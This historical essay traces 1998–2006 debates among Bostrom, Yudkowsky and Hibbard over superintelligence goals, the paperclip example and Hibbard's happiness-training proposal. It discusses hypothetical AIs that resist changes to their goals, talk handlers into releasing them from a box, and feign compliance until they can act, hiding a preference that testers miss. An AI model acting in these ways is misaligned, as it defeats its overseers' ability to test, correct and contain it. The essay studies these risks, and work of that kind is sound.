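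Bostrom's 1998 post is the earliest found on the list that so plainly separates what a superintelligence knows about morality from what it wants. This distinction is most of the orthogonality thesis, which he published under that name more than thirteen years later. The 1998 version is more cautious, because Bostrom said only that he was not certain intelligence brings morality, whereas the later thesis says intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. But he had already concluded that a good outcome depends on somebody choosing the right values, which is the weak reading of the default claim or very close to it.

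Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He worried that the builders might get the values wrong. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and described an AI that places a large value on human survival but defines it too rigidly. It keeps people alive, screaming, for googolplexes of years and forbids them to upload their minds into computers or even relieve their boredom. Yudkowsky said he would rather die quickly. He thought that errors in the initial values would either cancel out or accumulate, and that if they accumulated, nobody could say where the AI would end up.

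He estimated a 1% chance that "AI coercions", his term for values imposed from outside, could get people into paradise when they would otherwise be exterminated. Even that would require banning human intelligence enhancement or putting the same coercions on people. He proposed programming the AI to seek "*correct* answers" instead of any particular set of answers.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom each held half of the strong reading. Yudkowsky already believed that a sincere attempt to write human-friendly values into a machine would almost certainly fail, and his screaming immortals are an example of a goal that leaves out something essential. He was not a pessimist, because he thought nobody needed to make the attempt. Bostrom thought somebody did need to make it, and that it would probably work.

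Bostrom (1998), writing on 7 December, was fairly casual about how to make a superintelligence moral. He divided the job into defining a moral system that values our survival and giving the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The builders would not have to spell out every case, since the machine could work out how they meant the system to apply. He answered the question of what happens if they get it wrong with "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought the risk of Yudkowsky's nightmare was "pretty slim", and that safeguards could reduce it. One of his suggestions was a clause letting democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the other laws.

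Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that would run over anyone who tried to slow it down. Bostrom proposed that people take control of the Singularity early, before it accelerated.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also disagreed about whether people had the right to influence how superintelligences would treat humans. Yudkowsky thought that making sure they were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death. Bostrom replied that even if favouring human survival were slightly immoral, people should do it anyway, "simply because we want to survive". He added that it would be wise insurance even from Yudkowsky's point of view, in case human life turned out to have great moral value.

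Another subscriber, John Clark, doubted that anybody could hardwire safe behaviour into a machine far cleverer than its makers. Bostrom answered on 8 December that the trick was to choose the machine's values so it would not want to hurt people. He wrote that "you don't need any police" if nobody wants to commit crimes.

### Whether built-in values would last

The dispute resumed in February 1999, over whether a superintelligence would keep the values people gave it. Bostrom wanted respect for human rights to be one of its fundamental values. Billy Brown, a subscriber who argued with him for several days, objected that enforcing a fixed moral code on a thinking being was a form of mind control.

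Bostrom replied that no force was involved. The AI could be free to think about morality and to change its fundamental values, because it would not *want* to change them. He was tempted to define a fundamental value as a preference one would not want to change. Designers would just be choosing "human-friendly" values over "indifferent or hostile" ones. In a second message that day, he wrote that giving the machine a thorough understanding of human morality was not enough, since "the will must also be there".

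Bostrom took this as good news, and wrote that if the AI had the right value, people would have nothing to fear. He did not point out in February 1999 that the argument applies equally to a bad value. An AI that doesn't care about people will not want to start caring, however clever it becomes, so a mistake at the beginning would be about as permanent as a success.

Yudkowsky denied that built-in goals would last. In his view, an AI with the goal "make humans happy" would also know that its programmers had put the goal there. It would reason about goals in general, arrive at its own values with somewhat different priorities, and might go insane from the conflict. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared two AIs of nearly identical design. Bostrom's AI starts with the goal "maximize joy" and no justification for it, while Yudkowsky's has only goals that follow from reasons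 spread through its knowledge. Each AI eventually redesigns its goal system. Bostrom's may decide that the unexplained goal is an artefact of clumsy programming and leave it out, and after that, "Lord knows" what it will do. Yudkowsky's can rebuild its goals from the reasons.

One reply to Yudkowsky is that an AI that wants joy would reject a redesign that drops joy. Brown had raised a similar worry about an AI improving its goal system, and Bostrom had asked him, "Improve according to what standard?" This reply covers deliberate changes of values but doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's example, in which a botched translation loses the goal, because an accident can happen to an AI that would have hated the result. Yudkowsky also argued that people switch fundamental values "all the time", for instance when they change religion. Bostrom had allowed that fundamental values can change, but denied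 that anyone changes them by rational choice.

In Brown's best example, which concerned interpretation, an AI that begins with "harming humans is wrong" might extend this to all sentient life and then to all living things, and conclude that killing a cow is equivalent to killing a person. If it also believes that force is permissible to prevent murder, it might blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom thought designers could easily avoid this by giving the superintelligence a desire to interpret all its values the way its creators intended. He even thought superintelligence made the problem easier, because designers could state the values in human language. But they would still have to get that one desire right.

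A few days later Brown argued that posthumans would not suddenly become psychotic. If they adopted a morality that we disliked, he said, our own values would have led them to it, and that was as much as anyone had a right to expect. Bostrom answered on 28 February that people had a right to expect more if selection pressures produced AIs with selfish values, "indifferent to human welfare", and those AIs annihilated the human species and took its resources.

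That sentence states nearly all of the indifference claim, two years before Yudkowsky made the same claim in *Creating Friendly AI*. But Bostrom presented it as a hypothetical and gave it no probability. Earlier in the same message he had written that the danger would come only from "seriously superhuman malicious intellects", so he had not yet settled on indifference as the danger.

In *Moral behavior of SIs*, a message from the same month, Eric used game theory rather than objective morality to expect kind machines. He argued that humans are nice to each other largely because evolution favoured cooperative strategies, and that superintelligences with similar programming should discover the same strategies and treat people as valuable partners. His argument required that the superintelligences not be "overwhelmingly powerful" compared with humans, but under the power premise they would be.

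### Welcoming the successors, or refusing to build them

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took a different view in his books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and was happy for them to inherit the future. Someone who thinks this way can accept much of what the default claim predicts without counting it as bad. Yudkowsky was close to this position for a time, writing in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) that "our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors".

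Bostrom took from Moravec the more comforting idea that superintelligence might grow out of robot factories. Nobody would want to buy nasty robots, so the factories that made nice ones would multiply, and natural selection could favour human-friendly values. This works as long as people are the customers. Bostrom evidently saw that selection could also work against those values, because it produces the indifferent AIs in his message four days later.

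In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a much larger audience with his *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species, especially because their products might copy themselves, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous research. Joy was far more alarmed than Bostrom, but his argument did not depend on which goals people give a machine, and his remedy was closer to Butler's than to Bostrom's. Vinge had already rejected that remedy in 1993, arguing that forbidding such technology only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

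By September 2000 Yudkowsky had moved part of the way towards Bostrom's view. He told the list that he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals to use if there was no "meaning of life", which he had not believed two years earlier. He had divided his own goals in the same way, into one set if morality was objective and another if it was not, and this made him more confident that an AI could do so too.

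He remained an optimist. He was planning a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would protect people and settle their conflicts. He said he could write a complete set of instructions for it immediately if he had to, though he would need some dangerous shortcuts, mostly relying temporarily on trustworthy humans. He thought that if people got in the way of an AI whose goal was to be friendly to them, it would remove the interference without harming them, because harming them would defeat the goal. But he now believed that Friendly AI needed a document of its own, and that at some point he would have to "drop the things that I dropped everything else to do" and write it.

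## Bostrom's early papers and the paperclip example, 2001 to 2003

Bostrom tried out his argument about dangerous superintelligence on the Extropians list before he wrote about it for academic readers. In March 1999 Billy Brown wrote that he saw little chance of the Singularity being bad for humans. He thought a seed AI that quickly became a Power would move from nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed, and he couldn't see it caring about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom asked why not, and wrote that if our atoms were of the slightest use to the Power, everyone could die unless people had been "wise enough to make sure that the power is ethical".

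This sentence states the weak reading of the default claim. It requires no malice and hardly any motive, since a slight advantage is enough. But Bostrom was answering Brown's scenario, in which one AI becomes all-powerful almost at once, and he didn't say how likely he thought that was. The papers he published over the next four years discuss the same subject more cautiously.

### Fourth on a list of disasters

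Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) surveyed the ways humanity's future could go permanently wrong. He had presented an earlier version in April 2001 at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these risks into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (people survive but never develop further), shrieks (a posthuman future with very little of what would have been desirable) and whimpers (a slow loss of the things we value).

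The paper lists eleven bangs, roughly in order of how probable Bostrom thought they were. The first three are the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, just ahead of genetically engineered diseases.

Bostrom offered the ranking to start a discussion, not as a firm assertion, so it is only weak evidence of his views. Still, he had argued since 1997 that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades. If he had also thought that it would probably kill everyone, he would hardly have ranked it below the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. He thought it "misguided" to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. But he didn't divide that figure among the causes,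 so it isn't an estimate of the risk from AI.

In the three-sentence entry on superintelligence, Bostrom wrote that the makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, assuming its intellect gives it the power to do so. For example, they might "elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". In his scenario, people tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

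In this example, proving the theorem is a subgoal only for the person who requests it. He wants the proof for a reason, such as curiosity or a use for the result, and would drop the request if the work began to kill people. The machine has no higher goal that could tell it when to stop, so it would continue even if nobody would be left to read the answer.

Bostrom's calculator example also combines two older ideas. The machine obeys its instructions literally, as in Wiener's folk tales, but the deaths result from a convergent subgoal, which is to acquire more matter for computing power. Yudkowsky's "Riemann Hypothesis catastrophe" of 2001 has the same plot. Bostrom referred readers to a work, very probably one of Yudkowsky's, for further analysis, and cited it again beside the phrase "friendly superintelligence".

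Bostrom also lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the shrieks. In this version it takes over and carries out its faulty goals, but does not necessarily kill everyone. He thought the shrieks as a group had "substantial probability". They also include two scenarios in which the harm comes from someone getting exactly what they wanted: a single uploaded human mind enhances itself until nobody can compete with it, or a small group of people chooses the first superintelligence's goals to suit themselves.

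Bostrom gave far more space to a danger he had raised on the list in February 1999, that selection could favour minds without the values we care about. An appendix sets out the argument in eleven steps. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people. Those that spent nothing on unproductive "hobbies" would outcompete the rest, and the winning activities might not even involve consciousness. The only way to prevent this might be what Bostrom called a singleton, a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, which could steer evolution. His examples were a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, though the paper also lists superintelligence as a possible cause of extinction.

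### The paperclip maker and the willing servant

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) is only about superintelligence. He began by listing ways it would differ from other technologies, including that artificial intellects "need not have humanlike motives". He also warned that people very easily go wrong when they picture superintelligence as humanlike.

Bostrom's paper gave two examples to illustrate that a superintelligence's motives depend on its design and could be far better than ours or far worse. A superintelligence could have the supergoal of serving humanity, or one particular human, with no wish at all to revolt or free itself. It could equally have as its only goal "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. Later retellings mostly leave out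 the first example. It is missing, for instance, from LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference page on the forum that Yudkowsky founded.

The resistance follows from Bostrom's February 1999 argument on the Extropians list that an AI would not want to change its fundamental values. He now explained that an AI whose top goal is X judges every option by how much X it would lead to, and turning itself into an AI that wants Y would usually lead to less X. He compared this to friendship, saying that somebody who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend.

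In 1999 Bostrom had offered this argument only as reassurance. The paperclip example shows the same argument leading to a bad outcome, and by 2003 he had included both the reassuring case and the bad one in a single paper.

Bostrom limited the argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal. It need not apply to people, who have competing drives that change with their state and may have no top goal. He took this as a good reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure. But that design would preserve a mistaken goal, such as making paperclips, as well as a good one, whereas an AI with competing drives might drift away from either.

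Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival and be able to stop anyone from interfering with its top goal. He argued that keeping it on an isolated computer with only a text connection might not help, because it could persuade its handlers to let it out. As "preliminary experimental evidence", he cited Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which Yudkowsky played the confined AI and tried to talk another person into releasing him. The experiment tested how persuasive one human can be, and at most suggests that a superintelligence would be more persuasive.

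Bostrom argued that such a machine's first goal had to be right because nobody could correct the machine later, and he described two ways of getting it wrong. The creators might build it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system" and end up with a machine that turns first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories.

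Bostrom also described a "more subtle" failure, which he called a false utopia. The superintelligence brings about a world that we might now judge desirable, but in which "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost". People checking the design could approve such a plan, whereas they would object to one for endless paperclips. This is the closest the paper comes to the complexity-of-value claim. Bostrom gave no example, and no reason to think that most attempts to specify a good goal would end this way.

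Bostrom also thought that the machine could reduce the risk of badly worded goals. Its makers could ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence, or to work out what they really meant by a request. This only helps if the machine already has the goal of doing what they meant, as he had pointed out on the list in 1999. In the paper he then warned that none of this justified complacency about the choice of the top-level goal.

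About the paperclip goal itself he claimed only that it "seems perfectly possible". That is enough to refute someone who believes that intelligence guarantees good values, since one counterexample will do. It falls short of the mind-variety claim, which is about *most* possible minds, and Bostrom gave no view about which minds builders would actually produce. (The orthogonality thesis, which he named nine years later, is likewise about what is possible.)

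### The advice to hurry

At the end of the paperclip paper, Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He had written much the same in *Existential Risks*, which lists superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting".

Bostrom reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks regardless. He thought it would be better to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help people survive the separate risks of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to help them survive superintelligence. He allowed one exception. If it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, nanotechnology would help by making uploading much easier.

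A little algebra makes the assumption behind this visible. Let *s* be the probability that superintelligence ends in disaster and *n* the probability that nanotechnology does, if it comes first. Suppose also that a successful superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology. Then:

- risk if superintelligence comes first = s
- risk if nanotechnology comes first = n + (1 − n) × s

The second figure is larger for any *n* above zero, unless disaster from superintelligence is certain. But *s* is the same in both lines, which means the extra years do nothing to make superintelligence safer. If people used those years to study the problem and lowered the risk from *s* to *t*, waiting would be better whenever n + (1 − n) × t is less than s.

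How much research must achieve to justify delaying superintelligence depends heavily on how high the risk from superintelligence is to begin with. If nanotechnology carries a 10% risk, an invented figure, then a 20% risk from superintelligence would have to fall by nearly half, to below about 11%, for the delay to be worthwhile. A 90% risk would only have to fall below about 89%. Someone who expects superintelligence to go wrong should therefore welcome almost any delay that people use well, while someone who thinks it will probably go well has more reason to hurry.

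Bostrom's advice fits the more hopeful view, though it doesn't prove that he held it. He doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, so he may have thought no useful delay was possible. He also expected a friendly superintelligence to end disease and ageing, so each year of waiting would mean more illness and death. The advice more or less rules out that he both held the strong reading in 2003 and thought more time would help.

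### Who thought of paperclips first

Bostrom presented the 2003 paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, held from 28 July to 2 August, and it was on his website a few days later. The version now on the site is "slightly revised" from the printed one.

Yudkowsky had mentioned paperclips in public more than four months earlier. On 11 March 2003 he wrote to the Extropians list that the class of hostile AIs he worried about would disturb him less if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He seems to have been answering someone who, like Moravec, found it consoling that an AI that replaced us might have admirable qualities. He didn't explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea.

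This is the earliest known use of the example, but it doesn't show who thought of it. Speakers normally submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may have written his before March. He cited Yudkowsky twice, once for the AI-box experiment and once for friendliness as a top goal, but credited nobody for the paperclip example. The two men had been arguing since 1998. Either could have picked up the example from the other in an unrecorded conversation, or they could have thought of it independently.

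Yudkowsky believes that the paperclip example was his. He said so in February 2018 on the podcast of the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the original message, which he thought he had sent to either the Extropians list or SL4. Nobody seems to have claimed the money. He remembered writing about losing control of an AI's utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes, so that "tiny molecules shaped like paperclips" were the most efficient way of satisfying it. The March 2003 post contains none of this detail, so if he remembers correctly, there was another message.

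The message may have existed and been lost, since the Extropians archive has a gap in the early 2000s, or it may be in an archive that no one has read. An AI model searched SL4 and found no discussion of paperclips before June 2004, but it missed at least one exchange there, on 15 February 2004, in which Yudkowsky and another subscriber, Keith Henson, discussed a paperclip-making AI.

The standard reference pages have changed over time in whom they credit for the paperclip example. According to the old LessWrong page, Bostrom described it first. The edit history of a later version, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, shows that editors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between him and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and then Yudkowsky's post to the Extropians list. That post is the earliest mention found so far, but it doesn't settle who had the idea.

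### Where the AI's goal came from

In the usual version of the paperclip example, someone tells an AI to make paperclips and it follows the instruction to a harmful extreme. AI researchers now call this an outer alignment failure, meaning that people gave the AI the wrong goal. The remedy is to choose and state the goal better.

Yudkowsky said in December 2018 that he had meant something different. In his version, the builders fail so completely that the superintelligence ends up with a utility function that looks random to us, and that happens to get the most value per gram from tiny molecular structures resembling paperclips. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure, in which the builders aim for one goal, perhaps a good one, but the AI's internal processes settle on another that nobody chose. The example was accordingly renamed the "squiggle maximizer" on its Alignment Forum page,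 so that readers would not think of actual paperclips.

The difference matters for the default claim. If the danger is a badly chosen goal, careful builders may avoid it, and the example supports little more than the weak reading. The strong reading requires a reason why sincere efforts would fail, and the example provides one if an AI can end up with an arbitrary goal even when its builders have specified the right one.

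In Bostrom's 2003 paper, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing an AI's goal system, and a paperclip maker "could result". The paper is usually cited as the source of the story in which someone tells an AI to make paperclips, but nobody in it gives that instruction. Bostrom didn't say what the team had wanted or how the mistake led to paperclips. The word "designing" suggests a flawed plan more than a good plan that went wrong while the AI was developing, but his two sentences are too brief to settle which he meant.

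Yudkowsky's early messages do not settle the question either. His March 2003 sentence describes what the hostile AI does, but not how it came to want that. The SL4 exchange of February 2004 fits the usual telling better. Henson had suggested that the AI might think about what paperclips are for, then switch from metal to plastic, or to report covers, which hold papers together better. Yudkowsky asked why that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He wrote that people who want something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course".

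In that remark, the builder chooses the goal, but the remark is partly a joke, so it is weak evidence of what he had meant a year earlier. The exchange also illustrates the mistake described in *Existential Risks*. Henson sees a paperclip as a means of holding papers together, so a better fastener would do just as well, whereas the AI's supergoal is paperclips themselves. *Paperclip maximizer*, a later reference page by Yudkowsky and others, is equally literal. It defines the maximiser as an agent that takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips.

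Two messages from May 2003 come closer to his later account, though neither mentions paperclips. On 10 May Yudkowsky told Bill Hibbard, a critic of the Singularity Institute's plans, that the scary part was somebody getting the definitions wrong, so that the AI would not do what its builders expected. But a wrong definition is still a fault in what the builders specified. Yudkowsky also worried that people with enough computing power could produce an AI by brute force without understanding it. Such people would have little control over its goals.

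The other message, from 29 May, survives in Hibbard's reply. Yudkowsky considered an AI whose goal is human happiness, which experts on human behaviour have trained it to recognise in faces, voices and body language. He objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy the goal. The AI would appear to work until it had the physical power to replace people with mannequins.

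The mannequins resemble the molecular paperclips that Yudkowsky described in 2018. They are tiny and vast in number, and they satisfy the AI's goal in a way its builders never imagined. The builders did choose this goal, but it covers more than they realised. No known text from 2003 describes an AI that ends up making paperclips after its builders aimed at something else. Yudkowsky may be remembering a message that nobody has found, or he may have combined the March paperclips with the May mannequins at some point in the next fifteen years.

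## The 2003 dispute over training an AI to make people happy

Yudkowsky raised the mannequins as an objection to a real proposal for making superintelligent machines safe. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had proposed it, and he defended it against Yudkowsky on and off from December 2002 to June 2006. Nobody doubted that Hibbard meant well. They disagreed about whether a sincere attempt to build a kind machine would fail. That question separates the strong reading of the default claim from the weak one.

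### A machine that loves everyone

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about 100 years. He did not want to control them with anything like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He wrote that laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

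Hibbard wanted to give the machines emotions instead. He thought that any mind that learns needs values, which tell it what behaviour to repeat and what to avoid. AI researchers call this reinforcement learning: a system tries things, receives a positive or negative signal, and comes to favour whatever brings the positive one. In Hibbard's plan the signal would be human happiness, and the builders would work in stages:

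- They train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
- They hard-wire what those machines have learned into a more complex machine, as its innate values.
- They have the complex machine learn to predict people's future happiness, and use those predictions as values too.

Hibbard anticipated some of the problems. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person as a mother values each of her children. He also thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest. He hoped that voters would support laws requiring machines to love all humans, as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals. A year later, he made the same case for emotions over laws in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*.

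Yudkowsky's first objection, on SL4 in December 2002, was that a simple reinforcement system would stop learning new goals as soon as it could modify itself, because it would remove any part of itself that could change its present goals. Bostrom had made a similar argument in 1999, that an AI would keep its values, and Yudkowsky had rejected it at the time.

Hibbard welcomed the conclusion. If the machine refused every change that would make it worse at serving human happiness, it would be locked into serving people. He found it interesting that Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, had raised the opposite worry, that the machine's values might drift.

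Freezing the goals is good only if they are the right ones. Yudkowsky had also asked what would happen if people have goals beyond happiness, and how the design would recover from a philosophical mistake by its programmers. Hibbard granted that such mistakes were a major issue for any design, but he saw no conflict between happiness and other goals, because achieving a goal makes people happy. That is often true, but a man who wants his grandchildren to do well after his death won't be alive to enjoy the result. A machine built only to make him happy could tell him a comforting lie and do nothing for his grandchildren.

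### The critique of May 2003

In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, dated 9 May, Hibbard (2003) attacked the guidelines of the Singularity Institute (SIAI). His main complaint was that they ignored politics. He argued that the dangerous AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on a researcher's desktop, and that the corporations and governments that owned those computers would give the AIs their own values, such as profit or military power. He believed that only a strong public movement, working through elected governments, could force the owners to protect everyone else.

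He also complained that the guidelines used words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a rich organisation could define them to suit itself. The institute's definition of friendliness required an AI to understand most human minds well enough to work out what they share. Only a superintelligence could do that, so the guidelines let the AI's programmers choose its values during its early learning. Finally, he thought the institute's theory of intelligence gave too small a role to learning and sensory experience.

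Yudkowsky conceded much of this the next day, calling *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He said he could not write guidelines that would keep a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them. But he thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong danger, because many more people might destroy the world by accident than on purpose. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could give it fair ones, and that people who didn't know how were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

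This dismisses Hibbard's political worry too quickly. It assumes that nobody could successfully use an AI for selfish ends. If a company could build an AI that made money for its owners more or less as they intended, it would matter a great deal who the owners were. Yudkowsky thought that anyone with the skill to do this would not use it for something so "small and mean", but that is a guess about people's character more than an argument about AI.

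Hibbard answered on 11 May that safe AI was never certain, but that without a broad political movement unsafe AI was "a sure thing". On 26 May he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.0. Both men therefore held at least the weak reading of the default claim, but Hibbard expected the harm to come from the owners' selfishness, while Yudkowsky expected it to come from a goal that did not mean what its builders thought.

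In the same message Hibbard wrote that "values and intelligence are independent", meaning that there is no limit to how much intelligence a machine devoted to human happiness could apply to its task. He was answering the objection that such a machine could be no cleverer than humans. Out of context, the quotation looks like the orthogonality thesis, which came nine years later.

### How a simple value was supposed to grow

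Hibbard thought the builders could start the machine with simple measures of human happiness, without describing it in full, and the machine would learn the rest. In the 11 May message, he wrote that a baby loves its mother because of warmth, milk, touch and smiles, and that these simple values become connected to a rich set of values about her as its mind develops. He expected the same in "any truly intelligent AI".

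Durant Schoon, another subscriber, asked why an AI's values would grow richer at all, and why they would do so in the right way. He feared that an AI that followed its values literally would fill people with microscopic robots that adjusted their serotonin to keep them blissful. Hibbard replied on 16 May that brain chemicals give short-term but not long-term happiness, and that an intelligent AI would learn the difference. He said that values would grow richer through the same process as the creation of subgoals in the institute's own analysis.

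That comparison damages Hibbard's case. A subgoal lasts only as long as it serves the supergoal, as with Yudkowsky's wet sponge. A machine that values smiles would support family life, friendship and good work because they lead to smiles, and would drop them all if it found something that produced smiles more efficiently. People, however, still care about their mothers after they stop depending on them for food. The human mind somehow comes to value for their own sake things it first wanted as means, and Hibbard gave no reason to expect this of his machine. Yudkowsky had already argued in December that human morality came from particular evolutionary pressures that AIs would not share. He thought the builders would have to transfer that complexity to the AI because reinforcement alone would not produce it.

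### The draft law and the mannequins

Yudkowsky's standing challenge to people who wanted to regulate AI was to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard tried on 29 May, after warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. His draft required any learning machine capable of more than about 10^15 operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial value. Experts on human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

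In the strict version of his enforcement plan, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build such machines, apart from harmless applications that inspectors had exempted. Powerful chips would go only to certified computing centres, or would stop working if someone joined too many together without a certificate. The police would recruit informers among outlaw AI designers, who were bound to quarrel. These controls would be needed only until the Singularity, when the (hopefully safe) AIs could take over enforcement.

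Part of Yudkowsky's reply, sent the same day, survives in Hibbard's answer. Yudkowsky addressed the definition of happiness and ignored the chips and the police. He said that "euphoride", evidently a drug that causes euphoria, would satisfy the definition just as the mannequins would. He also said the AI would keep appearing to work for as long as it "calculates it cannot win such a battle once begun".

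A test might therefore miss the fault for two reasons. A weak AI may please people because it has no other way of getting smiles, so there is nothing yet for a tester to find. A more capable AI may already prefer mannequins and hide this until it is safe to act. Yudkowsky added that if he made regulations, he would ban Hibbard's reinforcement architecture, which he called "invariably fatal". This is the strong reading, in which the builders try sincerely and everyone dies, but the statement covers only Hibbard's design.

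Some arithmetic shows why a machine might prefer mannequins. Suppose that its recogniser gives everything it counts as a person a happiness score between −1 and 1, and that its goal is the total:

- six billion living people, all perfectly happy: 6 × 10^9 × 1 = 6 × 10^9
- 10^18 tiny figures with fixed smiles: 10^18 × 1 = 10^18

The figures score about 170 million times higher. Raw material would not be a problem. At a milligram each, 10^18 figures would weigh a billion tonnes, about as much as a cubic kilometre of water.

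The result depends on several assumptions:

- The recogniser gives a figure the same score as a happy person.
- The machine adds the scores up.
- Nothing else in its goal counts against killing people.
- It has the technology to make the figures and the power to stop anyone from interfering.
- Nobody corrects the recogniser before then.

Hibbard later objected to some of these. In June 2006 he asked Yudkowsky to consider a machine that averages happiness, so that larger numbers alone bring no gain, counts the dead as maximally unhappy, and gives unhappiness extra weight. These changes don't help much. Suppose that living people average 0.7, and that the machine kills them all and makes its 10^18 figures. The average is then (10^18 − 6 × 10^9) / (10^18 + 6 × 10^9), about one part in 80 million short of a perfect 1. For the average to drop to 0.7, each death would have to weigh about 50 million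 times as much as one happy figure, and the machine could always make more figures.

The example depends entirely on another condition on Hibbard's list, that the machine recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does. If the figures don't count as people, they score nothing and the example fails.

Hibbard did not address this directly in his reply of 30 May 2003. He wrote that intelligence consists of predicting the long-term effects of behaviour on one's values, so an intelligent machine would learn that human happiness goes with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him, but he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He also wrote that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe "by eliminating intelligence".

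Long-term prediction deals reasonably well with the case of a drug that eventually makes people miserable, but not with the mannequins. They would keep smiling for as long as the machine maintained them, and a machine that was better at prediction would only discover them sooner. Hibbard cares about his wife and not just about the sound, so he wouldn't swap her for a doll. His case is some evidence that a mind can start with simple signals and end up caring about the person behind them, but it may not apply to an AI, because he was born with a human brain.

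Hibbard also objected that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any "grounded" definition of values, meaning one tied to something the machine can observe. He seems to have been right, but if every observable sign of happiness can occur without happiness, the problem is general, and he had given no reason to think it was imaginary.

### Smiley faces

The argument started again in June 2006, when Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, asked for comments on his chapters for a book that Bostrom was editing. In one chapter he used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of how to fail, and asked whether a machine built that way would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

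Yudkowsky also told an old story about the US Army. In the fuller version he told later, researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classifies another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never found the story's source, so it serves as an illustration rather than evidence.

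Hibbard replied on 5 June that he had never proposed using such a network. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, it would recognize human expressions better than we do and would "certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page on the dispute, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique of this kind of scenario, describes this reaction as the majority lay opinion.

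Hibbard treated two questions as one: whether the AI can tell a person from a picture, and whether its goal counts only the person. An AI could tell them apart and still have a goal that counts both, and improving that ability wouldn't change the goal. Yudkowsky made this point on 12 June. A machine can tell two images apart by noticing that they differ, but to sort them as its builders would, it needs to know something about what the builders want, which the images don't show.

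Hibbard's own 2001 design shows how a highly intelligent machine could still end up with a crude goal. In that design, relatively simple machines learn to recognize happiness, and the builders then hard-wire the result into a much more intelligent machine. That machine would know that a smiley face isn't a person, but its goal would still be whatever the simple machines had learned. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI isn't given its code to review and hand back if the code does the wrong thing, because "the AI *is* the code".

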